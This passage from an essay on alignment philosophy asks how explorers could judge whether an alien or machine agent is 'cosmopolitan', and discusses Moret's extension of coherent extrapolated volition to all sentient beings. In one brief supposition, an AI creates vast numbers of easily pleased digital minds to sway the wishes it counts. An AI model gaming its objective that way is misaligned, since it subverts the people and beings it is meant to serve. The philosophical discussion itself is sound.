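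Which failures matter depends on the definition. If "cosmopolitan" refers to a role, the most important test is whether the agent helps those who can't repay it, and the beneficiaries' complaints mainly show what is peculiar about its idea of their good. If the word refers to a fixed human standard, those complaints can be enough to disqualify an agent that passes every other test. Most humans would also fail some of the tests, such as the test of how much they would give up for chickens.

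### Who picks the tests

Each of the four agents could design a test on which it would score highest. The trader would ask whether an agent keeps its promises, and the collector would count surviving species. The merger would measure how much of itself an agent was willing to change for a stranger, a test on which humans would score very badly.

The 2026 post that examined the assumptions behind Bostrom's cosmic host discusses a similar difficulty, which its author calls a recognition problem. The author reads Yudkowsky as claiming that no values are both complex and non-human in origin. That claim is trivially true if "complex" just means shaped like human values, and untestable if alien values could be complex in ways humans can't recognize. The same objection applies to "cosmopolitan". If the word means caring about others as humans do, then trivially an alien must become partly human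 to deserve it. If aliens care in ways we can't recognize, explorers may record indifference wherever they go.

The charge of triviality is the easier one to answer. We can test whether an agent helps those who can't repay it, and how much it will give up to do so, without referring to human values. A machine devoted to prime heaps could pass both tests while one that loved music and children failed them. The results can also surprise the tests' designers, as they did with the chimpanzees.

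The worry about recognition is harder to answer. A machine might devote itself to minds so slow that each thought took a century, and we would see it rearranging dust clouds for no apparent reason. We might eventually find the pattern, as readers of Yudkowsky's story find the prime numbers behind the sorters' heaps, but there is no guarantee that we would. Bostrom suggests that humility is the right attitude for a civilization as junior as ours. Humility is a good reason to distrust the conclusion that a machine is indifferent, but the explorers would still need to know what to measure instead.

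We could make the choice of tests less human by giving other minds a say in it. Moret's proposal could do this, although he meant it as a goal for a superintelligence, not a way of judging aliens. He starts from coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that such an AI should carry out what humanity would want on reflection, and extends it to every sentient being, including animals and digital minds. He asks how we would feel about an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive whose company built it. Perhaps these people would care about everyone else on reflection, but nobody outside the group would want to depend on that. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, animals would have to depend on human reflection in the same way, and factory farming gives even more reason for concern in their case.

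Yudkowsky has objected that animals' extrapolated wishes might lead to an outcome we would hate, and that including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included. Moret replies that the victims' wish not to suffer would count heavily against any predator's wish to hunt. He adds that past decision-makers could have used the fairness argument to exclude powerless humans. He seems right that unpopularity is a poor reason for excluding someone. His confidence about the outcome seems less justified, since he also says we have no idea what a squirrel would want after so much improvement.

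Using Moret's proposal to choose tests would move the human decision to an earlier stage. Somebody must decide who counts, how to find out what they want and how to combine the answers, and Moret accepts that we can't let the AI decide who counts. He includes anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so a civilization of minds that certainly felt nothing would have no vote, even if it wanted one. If the AI could count the wishes of beings it was about to create, it might create vast numbers of digital minds that were very easy to please. To prevent this, Moret counts new beings only once they exist and lets those already included decide which new ones to create.

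Moret is unsure that anyone should try the proposal, because a slightly faulty version might create enormous numbers of digital minds without detecting that they were suffering. He also denies that the proposal is a theory of what goodness is, so even a unanimous vote of all sentient beings would not give the explorers a standard that belonged to the universe itself.

But humans can choose a standard that isn't arbitrary. Requiring the machine to like vanilla ice cream would be arbitrary, because it makes no difference to the inhabitants. When the explorers ask whether the inhabitants are terrified of the machine, they also rely on a human idea of what matters, but their reason for asking is about the inhabitants. Carlsmith points out that much of human ethics and politics already deals with how to treat people whose values differ from our own, and that we have had some chance to learn what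 works. Asking the beneficiaries and trading places both come from that experience, and asking the beneficiaries gives part of the decision to someone who may not be human. But the merger could also give reasons for its own test that are about the inhabitants.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Two explorers might disagree about whether the machine would abandon the inhabitants if they could never repay it. This is a factual question, even if neither explorer ever finds out the answer. So are the questions of how much the machine would give up, which minds it would help, and whether the inhabitants approve of it today. Soares and Christiano's dispute over whether an AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on weak agents is also mostly factual. What the inhabitants would want after long reflection is a factual question only if it has a definite answer, and Conitzer doubts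 that it does for ants.

Suppose the explorers have met the merger and agree on every entry in its column, but one calls it cosmopolitan and the other refuses to. Further observation will not help, because they disagree about how to use the word. They could drop it and say that the merger cares about every mind for its own sake and changes them all without their consent. This description would leave nothing out, and they could describe the missionary sorter in the same way.

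If they still disagreed about whether to welcome the merger or blow up a star to prevent it, a better vocabulary would not resolve the disagreement, just as it would not have resolved the argument among Yudkowsky's readers about the Superhappies.
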